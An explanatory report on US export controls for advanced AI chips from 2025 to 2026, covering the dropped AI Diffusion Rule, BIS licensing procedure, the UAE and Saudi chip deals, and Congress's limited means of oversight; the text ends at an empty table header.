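# Congressional oversight of AI chip deals: can safeguards be required without a formal export rule?

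## What is an AI chip deal, and who decides on exports?

An AI chip deal is an arrangement between the US executive branch and a foreign government or a company that opens the way to exports of advanced AI chips. The term has no legal definition, and journalists use it loosely. It became prominent in May 2025, when President Trump announced several such arrangements in the Gulf. That same week, on 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, according to a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Members of Congress from both parties have since asked what safeguards the deals contain and who can enforce them.

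### The chips

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units, which carry out a very large number of calculations in parallel. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, divides their use into training, in which developers build a model by running huge datasets through it, and inference, the daily work of running the finished model for its users. Both need a lot of computing power, so a country's stock of chips limits how many models it can build and how widely it can use them.

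Three Nvidia names come up often. The H20 is the weakest, and Nvidia designed it for China to fall just below the thresholds in US export rules. The H200 is far more powerful. Blackwell is a family of chips one generation ahead of the H200 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

US officials favor restricting chip exports to China because they want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons systems that run on AI, and because they believe China cannot make enough good chips of its own. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser whom Khawam quotes, calls this shortage "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". The United States can exploit the shortage because its companies design the chips, a partner firm in Taiwan manufactures them, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms build the manufacturing equipment.

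David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when the policy changed, made the opposite argument, that Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American chips, while a ban gives the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. That reasoning lay behind the decision to let H200s into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

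### From Congress to the exporter

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has delegated part of that power to the president by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains. The relevant statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civil and military applications. Earlier export-control laws had expiry dates, and Congress often let them lapse. Presidents then used emergency powers to maintain the controls for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. ECRA has no expiry date, which made the system more stable but also means that no renewal deadline forces the executive to bargain with Congress.

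Under ECRA, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR's control list gives each sensitive item a number. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The regulations still apply after the goods leave the United States, so a buyer may also need permission to resell a chip to another country or to another company in the same country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories, including those in Taiwan, make with US technology.

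An exporter starts by checking what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The sale may need no authorisation, or it may qualify for a licence exception, which lets the company ship without applying as long as it meets the exception's terms. Otherwise the company needs a licence. Under the U.S. Code, Commerce can also tell a particular company that it must have a licence, without changing the published rules.

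Destination matters a great deal, and the EAR sort countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, which have more exceptions available. The D groups mark different concerns: D:1 national security, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. BIS can move a country to another group or impose a licence requirement on named countries regardless of group. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS imposed such requirements for AI chips on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand on 19 November 2026, citing the risk of diversion.

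The Entity List restricts exports to specific parties rather than whole countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes it as a list of parties the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of becoming involved. BIS typically requires a licence for shipments to a listed party and presumes denial for some of them, but it can still approve a sale (Congressional Research Service, 2021). How often it does so depends on who runs the bureau. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler complained that before the Trump administration officials had rubber-stamped licences even for companies on the list.

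The agency formally responsible for an export rule does not always write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

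### A thousand chips for Abu Dhabi

Suppose that in August 2026 an American server maker wants to sell 1,000 H200 chips to a privately owned data centre in Abu Dhabi. The order would be modest compared with the 18,000 chips Nvidia announced for a single Saudi project in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has been in Group A:5 since July 2026, but a private company there can receive AI chips without a licence only if BIS has approved it by name. This buyer has not been approved, so the seller must apply for a licence.

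The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, one part of the EAR, sets out the procedure. The seller describes the chips, the buyer, the end users and the purpose. BIS has nine days from registering the application to complete its first review. Its officers check the classification, ask for missing papers, and use whatever intelligence they have to consider how reliable each party is. They can then approve the sale or tell the seller that they intend to refuse it, but they would probably refer a case like this one to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have the right to see any application.

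Defense focuses on national security and regional stability, and Energy focuses on nuclear proliferation. State covers the widest range of issues, from missile technology to sanctions. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and must give legal grounds for a denial. If a department misses the deadline, BIS may treat it as having no objection. The departments may not all have the same information. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site, and GAO found that only a limited number of staff at Defense and Energy could access it. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure and get the whole file.

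When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where more senior officials vote within 11 days. A department that still dissents has five days to appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries, which has another 11 days to vote. After that, the head of a dissenting department has five days to appeal to the president. The full procedure's deadlines total 90 days, the limit for settling an application or sending it to the White House, but the president has no deadline for deciding.

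A case can run past the time limit because some steps don't count toward it. BIS may order a pre-licence check to confirm that the Abu Dhabi company exists and is what it claims to be. If the company or the UAE government prevents the check, that is a factor in the licensing decision. The United States may also want the UAE government's assurance about how the buyer will use the chips, and State has to request it. Time that BIS and the seller spend negotiating conditions is also excluded from the limit.

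If BIS approves an application, the licence covers only the chips, uses and parties named in it, and the seller must tell the buyer which conditions apply to the buyer. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the start, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. Departments often argue hard over the conditions, but Defense officials showed GAO seven licences from which, they said, BIS had dropped conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licences and described those conditions as repetitive or irrelevant to the sale. It accepted GAO's recommendation that it consult the other departments before removing conditions.

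The chips now travel to Abu Dhabi, and the seller files the shipment in the government's electronic export records. BIS may later send someone to check that the chips are at the location listed in the licence. Whether it does depends on staffing. In July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. In 2023 it processed 37,943 licence applications and carried out 1,509 checks worldwide, including those before and after shipment, across all types of controlled products.

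Congress has no decision-making role at any stage. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require the executive branch to notify congressional committees before it issues a licence in a few narrow cases, such as militarily significant exports to Iran, North Korea or Syria, but these do not include chip licences for the UAE.

### Four meanings of "deal"

The term "deal" covers at least four things, with different legal effects. One is a framework between governments, such as the US–UAE framework on technology cooperation that Commerce announced in May 2025 along with plans for a very large data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi. Such a framework sets out what the two governments intend, but individual shipments still need whatever authorisation the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require.

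Other deals are commercial agreements between companies. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* included among that week's deals Nvidia's sale of 18,000 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and a $10 billion partnership between Humain and AMD. The government's role is to license the exports, and BIS issued guidance the same week that Commerce would have to approve them. A company may therefore announce a sale well before officials settle the terms for exporting the chips.

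Sometimes the US grants this favourable treatment through a published rule. The clearest case is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which moved the UAE into Group A:5 and let its government agencies and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. Those recipients no longer go through the review described in the imaginary data centre example. The rule cites the 2025 framework, so one "deal" can lead to another with a different legal form.

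Finally, some arrangements involve payments, which do not help keep track of chips. The administration's policy on H200 sales to China included a 25 percent charge for the US Treasury, in the form of a tariff on chips ultimately destined for China. The form matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the licensing section that follows *Administration of export controls* in the U.S. Code bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Khawam notes that critics question whether the tariff is lawful.

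### The committees

Several committees of Congress have a hand in all this, and their powers differ.

- House Foreign Affairs handles export-control bills in the House and questions the head of BIS in hearings.
- Senate Banking has the equivalent role in the Senate, so its chairman can hold up or release a chip bill.
- The House Select Committee on China investigates and recommends, but it cannot itself move legislation.
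- The appropriations committees of both chambers decide what BIS can spend. For 2027 the administration asked them to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and its overseas enforcement staff from 25 to 65.

Events in the second half of 2026 showed the chairmen's power. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by mid-July an effort was under way to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. The House text of the defence bill, dated 8 December, contains all three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Congress had not yet passed the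 defence bill on that date.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | GAO |
| April 2025 | The administration bans H20 sales to China, then reverses itself in July | Khawam |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Federal Register |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces the US–UAE technology framework | Axios |
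| December 2025 | The administration says it will allow H200 sales to China | Khawam |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes the rule on case-by-case review of H200 exports to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 21 January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs passes the AI OVERWATCH Act, 42 to 2 | Khawam |
| 10 July 2026 | The rule favouring the UAE takes effect | Federal Register |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and covers remote access to chips | Morrison Foerster |
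| 8 December 2026 | The House text of the defence bill includes three export-control bills | AIAIAI.FYI |

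## Which export rules applied once the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped?

From 13 May 2025 to 19 November 2026, the EAR required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. This requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS enforced it only for certain destinations and buyers. Exporters had to find out which ones from a press release, then a guidance document, and eventually the preamble to a rule about the UAE.

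### What the January 2025 rule would have done

The Biden administration issued the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last week in office. Until then, exporters of top-end chips needed a licence to ship to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Since November 2023 they had also needed one to supply any customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operated. The new rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world but relaxed it for countries the US government trusted.

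The AI Diffusion Rule had three tiers, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the repeal. A small group of close allies could buy chips without limits, while China and other embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. More than 120 countries in between, across Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and parts of Europe, faced national caps on computing power. American cloud companies also faced limits on how much of their computing power they could place outside the allied countries.

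Data-centre operators could get better terms by accepting security requirements. The rule expanded the Data Center Validated End User programme, in which BIS vets an operator once and then lets it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" would get the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them.

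The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so BIS required authorisation to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Companies would also have had to treat certain training of such models as a warning sign of diversion, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), and to check whether the finished weights could lawfully go to their destination.

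Chipmakers and cloud companies disliked the limits on what they could sell abroad. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, warned that if the rest of the world could not fully adopt American technology, other technologies would replace it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, said the rule would have handed key markets to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said American leadership depended on keeping the trust of other countries. But the executives asked for the controls to be changed rather than removed. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, said the government could calibrate controls to protect national security and still spread American AI, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*. Partner governments also protested, Morrison Foerster notes.

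### How a press release displaced a regulation

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, that its officials would not enforce the rule in the meantime, and that a replacement would follow "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Only the instruction not to enforce the rule took effect immediately. BIS described the rescission as "announced" on its website but "initiated" in the PDF of the same press release.

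An agency repeals a regulation by publishing another one. Commerce accepted this and told GAO that the Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal process was finished. But BIS also decides which violations to pursue, and promising to pursue none has much the same practical effect as repealing the rule.

In early 2026, an exporter could have shipped H200s to a Brazilian-owned data centre without a licence and expected no penalty, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement for Brazil. The regulation still required a licence, however, and BIS could have resumed enforcement with another press release. Pillsbury, a law firm, writes that this left companies to make "risk-based decisions". According to GAO, BIS had also in effect suspended the rule's new licence exceptions, which would have helped companies.

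### Did the older China controls survive?

The press release also cast doubt on the November 2023 control, which was meant to stop a Chinese company from ordering chips through a subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia. The control originally had its own paragraph in section 744.23 of the EAR. Wise (2026) explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* that the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older control still applied.

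BIS took just over a year to answer. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, it said the 2023 requirement still applied to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places (Holland & Knight, 2026). The non-enforcement policy covered only sales that did not involve such companies.

BIS presented this as a clarification, so it applied to past sales too. An exporter that had read the press release as more permissive and shipped to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia might have broken the law. Wise advised companies reviewing past sales to consider whether to report themselves. But the guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators that already had the chips to stop using or servicing them, at least until further notice.

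Chip factories still faced a similar problem. Under BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a factory such as Taiwan's TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips that need a licence, unless BIS has approved the designer or the factory can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. The presumption matters much less for customers outside China if BIS does not enforce the worldwide requirement. BIS still maintained these provisions in April 2026, when it postponed one of their deadlines (BIS, 2026).

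John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, supported the decision to drop the Diffusion Rule. But he wrote to Kessler, the head of BIS, that the announcement had left it unclear whether factories could skip the checks for unapproved designers outside China. He wrote that Huawei had used a front company to obtain millions of AI chip dies (unpackaged pieces of silicon) from TSMC through such sales in 2023 and 2024. He suggested either more guidance or a formal rescission that restored a separate requirement for factories, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

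By July 2026 BIS was relying on the worldwide licence requirement it had earlier disowned. In the Federal Register notice of the UAE rule, it acknowledged that the requirement was still in the EAR. It said it was enforcing it for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, and for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE rule moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5, so under this policy most buyers there would have needed no licence. BIS avoided this by announcing that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, except for recipients it had approved. The hypothetical sale of 1,000 chips to Abu Dhabi in August 2026 therefore needed a licence because BIS was still enforcing a Biden-era provision there.

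### What Congress could review

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule. Commerce did not regard its press release as a rule. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO in November 2025 to decide whether it was one.

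Commerce argued that the press release only began a process and told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not final, so Congress had no rescission to review yet. But GAO found that the non-enforcement policy was final. The policy applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered and suspended their licensing and reporting duties.

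GAO had to explain why the BIS press release differed from ordinary enforcement discretion. In 2018, GAO had found that a Justice Department memorandum ordering "zero-tolerance" prosecution of illegal border crossings changed how strictly the government applied the immigration laws but not what those laws required. It found a closer parallel in a January 2026 case, in which the credit union regulator had used a press statement to end a reporting duty. GAO had treated that statement as a rule, and it did the same with the BIS press release.

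Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. The decision supported Congress's claim to a vote on announcements of this kind, but it did not make BIS enforce the Diffusion Rule, as the UAE notice showed two months later. A vote to reject the press release would have been awkward because it would have cancelled the non-enforcement policy and revived a rule that Cruz and many other Republicans opposed.

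### The replacement that BIS withdrew

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI securely. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. On 13 March that office announced that BIS had withdrawn the draft, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), which links the draft to the agenda entry. GAO wrote in May that it knew of no steps BIS had taken to rescind and replace the Diffusion Rule, though BIS had already submitted and withdrawn this draft.

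On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and was focusing on "new rulemaking" instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The law firm's paraphrase does not explain how new rulemaking would differ from a replacement. Kessler did not raise the subject in his prepared testimony that day, which was mostly about his enforcement budget. He probably meant that BIS would write narrower rules for particular countries or problems instead of one framework for the world. The UAE rule, published four days earlier, fits that description, and so does the rule that followed in November.

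The November rule finally removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the data-centre programme and the controls on model weights. In their place, BIS codified the licence requirements it was already enforcing for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five new countries. Sales there to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS kept a few parts of the Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

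The table shows how far the published requirement for the most powerful chips and BIS's enforcement of it drifted apart.

| Period | Published licence requirement | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | The published requirement |
| 13 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Worldwide | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5; unclear for D:5 and Macau companies operating elsewhere |
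| 31 May to 9 July 2026 | Worldwide | The same groups, and D:5 and Macau companies anywhere |
| 10 July to 18 November 2026 | Worldwide | As before, plus the UAE except for approved recipients |
| From 19 November 2026 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and five named countries, with separate controls on data centres serving D:5 and Macau companies | The published requirement |

### Flexibility against certainty

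The main argument for working without a general rule is that BIS can act quickly and offer each ally its own terms. BIS stopped the unpopular AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with it. Informal guidance can also tighten controls quickly, as the May 2026 guidance did. Morgan Lewis calls the UAE's treatment a "bespoke model" and expects it to serve as the template for other partners.

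But BIS can publish rules quickly, because ECRA exempts them from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The UAE rule took effect on the day BIS released it, and the November rule took effect three days after its release. Consultation requirements therefore cannot explain why the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months.

Critics complain that informal policy is uncertain and easy to reverse. Published rules can be easy to reverse too, since BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months of issuing it. Uncertainty is the more serious problem, and it bothered even people who were glad to see the rule go. Representative Alford, a Missouri Republican who believed the rule would have helped China, asked Commerce for a quick replacement to give American companies "a stable environment" (Alford, 2025).

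The security conditions disappeared along with the caps. An operator in Brazil had little reason to accept them once BIS no longer required a licence to ship chips there. In July 2025, Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican colleague on the Banking Committee, asked the administration to bring back the provisions against misuse, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS did not restore the data-centre programme, so any safeguards for such buyers had to come from the deals or from individual licences.

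## What do the UAE and Saudi agreements bind anyone to do?

In the best-known deals, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia announced partnerships with the United States, promised large investments there, and gave assurances that the chips would be secure. Outsiders know about those assurances mostly from press releases, which summarise the commitments without giving their wording. The export licences that followed do bind the companies that use them, but Commerce has not published their conditions.

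### The Abu Dhabi campus

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the project in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how many chips they can run. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million Blackwell B200 chips (The National, 2025).

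Commerce's press release has the most specific security terms that either government announced. The campus's computing power is for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments would also work together on know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting the chips. Commerce did not explain who approves a provider or what the checks involve.

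The joint statement issued a day later, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is four short paragraphs long. It refers to "a set of joint commitments" and to "robust US security standards" for the campus, but does not list the commitments or identify the standards. The governments also agree to make investment in the United States easier for Emirati funds and to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

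The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) is clearer about what the UAE promised in return. The UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as its own. This was meant to support the ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment pledge it made in March. It would also bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and prevent diversion. Anyone could check the data-centre promise by comparing capacity in the two countries, though the White House gave no deadline. The promise about regulations is much harder to check without knowing which ones the UAE agreed to change.

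The governments probably agreed on more than the joint statement contains. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a trade group, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, signed a document intended to manage chip exports, security and access to technology. The joint statement has almost nothing on those subjects, so it is unlikely to be the full text of what they signed.

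The figure most often attached to the deal, 500,000 chips a year, doesn't appear in any of these official statements. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE could be allowed to import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips annually from 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The number fits the size of the project. Heim's estimate works out at about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 500,000 chips would need about 1 gigawatt, the whole of the first phase. Still, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the figure is a ceiling, a target or an early negotiating position.

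### The Saudi memorandum

The Saudi arrangements are vaguer than the UAE's. On the same trip in May 2025, Trump announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The chip sales to Humain that Nvidia and AMD announced that week were commercial contracts.

The U.S. and Saudi governments reached an agreement on AI in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes the terms of the AI memorandum of understanding in one sentence. The memorandum would give the kingdom access to leading American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", but the White House named no safeguards.

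Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, also announced a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that week, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*. The partnership may be the memorandum under another name. The State Department said the partnership covered the supply of advanced semiconductors and AI infrastructure, applications, training and investment, according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025).

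### Licences for G42 and Humain

The first large approvals came on 19 November 2025. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The limit is on computing power (Bloomberg Government, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025), so a company could presumably buy more chips if they were weaker.

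G42's allowance was a small start, at 7 percent of the reported annual ceiling for the UAE. At Heim's ratio, the chips would need about 70 megawatts, or somewhat more because GB300s use more power than B200s.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised BIS would monitor compliance. It also said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests officials were still working out some details at the time. People familiar with the decision would not describe the conditions to Bloomberg's reporter (Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*).

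G42's security plans continued to develop after the approval. In February 2026 it said it intended to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for exporting, deploying and looking after American chips (The National, 2026). After a US–UAE working group met on 26 March, the State Department said that the UAE would continue to get chips "with demonstrable security compliance", and that G42 had made progress on its Regulated Technology Environment, which was already operating. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), G42 and its American partners were still only exploring a "common operating picture" in March. The name suggests that both sides would see the same information about the chips.

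Less is known about deliveries. SendTech Times, a minor technology site, reported that the UAE had received its first shipment of Nvidia processors before Al Mubarak visited Washington in mid-2026, but did not give a quantity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* both reported in December 2026 that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished the two buildings that will house the campus's first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. That is close to the schedule in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), which planned 200 megawatts for 2026, although commissioning may run into 2027. It is unclear how many of their 35,000 chips either G42 or Humain has received.

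### Treaties, executive agreements and memoranda

The legal force of a promise between governments depends on its form. A treaty binds the United States under international law, and the president can make one only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement is equally binding internationally but doesn't need that vote. The president makes it under a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. About 94 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, according to the court opinion in LAW.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026).

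Governments can also sign a non-binding instrument, often called a memorandum, framework or joint statement, which records what each side intends to do but creates no legal duty to do it. If one side doesn't follow through, the other can protest or withdraw its cooperation, but it has no legal claim. In a 2025 submission quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the US government described such instruments as a way to make political commitments with minimal procedure.

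The titles of the Gulf documents suggest that they are non-binding, but a memorandum can be binding if the parties intend it to be, and the official statements do not address the question. This may make little practical difference to the security terms. If the UAE let chips reach China, the United States would be more likely to stop issuing licences than to bring an international legal claim, and it could stop issuing them whether or not the documents are binding.

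No law covering AI chips requires the executive to send Congress the text of an agreement and then wait before it can take effect, but civil nuclear cooperation is subject to such a law. The Congressional Research Service (2023) calls this type of law "report-and-wait". In November 2025 the US and Saudi governments also announced that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear cooperation. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, that cooperation needs a binding agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, which the president must first submit to Congress.

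### What the Case-Zablocki Act requires

A weaker law, the Case-Zablocki Act, applies to many binding and non-binding agreements. Congress passed it in 1972 because presidents were making international commitments without its knowledge. The Act at first covered only binding agreements. As administrations made more non-binding ones, Congress amended it in 2022 to cover "qualifying non-binding instruments" too, effective September 2023.

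The current reporting rules are in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. If the UAE document qualifies, Commerce had until 30 May 2025 to give the text to the State Department, 15 days after Lutnick signed it. State then had to send it to Congress in its next monthly report, by the end of June, with a detailed account of the legal authority for it. Once the document took effect, State had to submit a second report and, within roughly 120 days, post the text on its website.

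The text includes side letters, annexes, and any implementing arrangements the governments made at around the same time. The chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee can ask for the text of later implementing arrangements, and the State Department has 30 days to provide it. So if the US and UAE governments have since agreed on detailed rules for the campus, either party's leader on those committees could demand them.

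A non-binding document can qualify in two ways. The first is by being reasonably likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. Under the State Department's regulation, issued in *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), officials should consider factors such as the document's importance to relations with the other country and the level of public or congressional interest. The Gulf documents seem to meet this test easily, since the White House called the UAE's commitments "historic".

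The other way is for the chair or senior minority member of one of the two committees to write to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations wrote about US arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, State included the text in its May report. The minority party can therefore obtain a document without winning a vote, as long as it knows the document exists.

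The Act has several gaps that matter for chip deals.

- State sends its reports to the party leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. That leaves out Senate Banking and the Select Committee on China.
- State does not have to publish a document that contains classified information or anything else that US law exempts from disclosure. Confidential details about a company's chip orders might be enough to keep a whole agreement off the website, although Congress would still receive it.
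- The licences for G42 and Humain probably fall outside the Act, because a licence is a permission under US law and not an agreement with a foreign party.
- The Act has no penalty for failing to report. Congress did restrict spending on unreported agreements for the fiscal years 2005 to 2007, but that restriction has lapsed.

Reporting a deal also doesn't give Congress a say in it. In its report on the 2022 amendment, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the Act "only the starting point" and wrote that it did not replace consultation with Congress.

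### Did State report the Gulf agreements?

It is unclear whether State sent Congress the UAE document or the Saudi AI memorandum, or published either one. In September 2026, the Congressional Research Service reviewed a selection of State's published reports. The review mentions an agreement with Saudi Arabia on car safety standards but neither AI document. Because it covers only some of the reports, this omission proves little about whether State sent or published the AI documents.

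The State Department sent nearly a third of 311 agreements and instruments to Congress late between October 2023 and March 2025, according to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026). It also did not track whether other agencies submitted their documents on time, which matters here because the Commerce Department signed the UAE document.

State then stopped posting documents in July 2025, when it laid off many of its staff, and resumed only sporadically late that year, according to Anderson (2026), in *Why We’re Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*. If the Gulf documents took effect on signing, State should have published the UAE one by about mid-September 2025 and the Saudi one by about mid-March 2026. Both dates fall in the period when it was publishing very little. By September 2026 it had at least partly caught up, with information on legal authority available through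 July 2026. But it posts non-binding texts in separate monthly files, and GAO found no way to search the site by country or subject.

Anderson is an editor at Lawfare, a national security law publication that sued State in March 2026 over the missing documents. The case summary by CREW, the watchdog group representing Lawfare, lists agreements that include Saudi and Qatari deals on defence sales and investment from May 2025, but not the UAE AI framework. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge allowed the claims about agreements Lawfare had identified, which made up most of the suit, and dismissed a broader claim about State's future compliance, according to LAW.co. Anyone seeking a court order to release the UAE document would therefore probably have to ask for it specifically.

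The table sets out what each party has promised and what could follow if it fails to deliver.

| Undertaking | Who must carry it out | What the public can read | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
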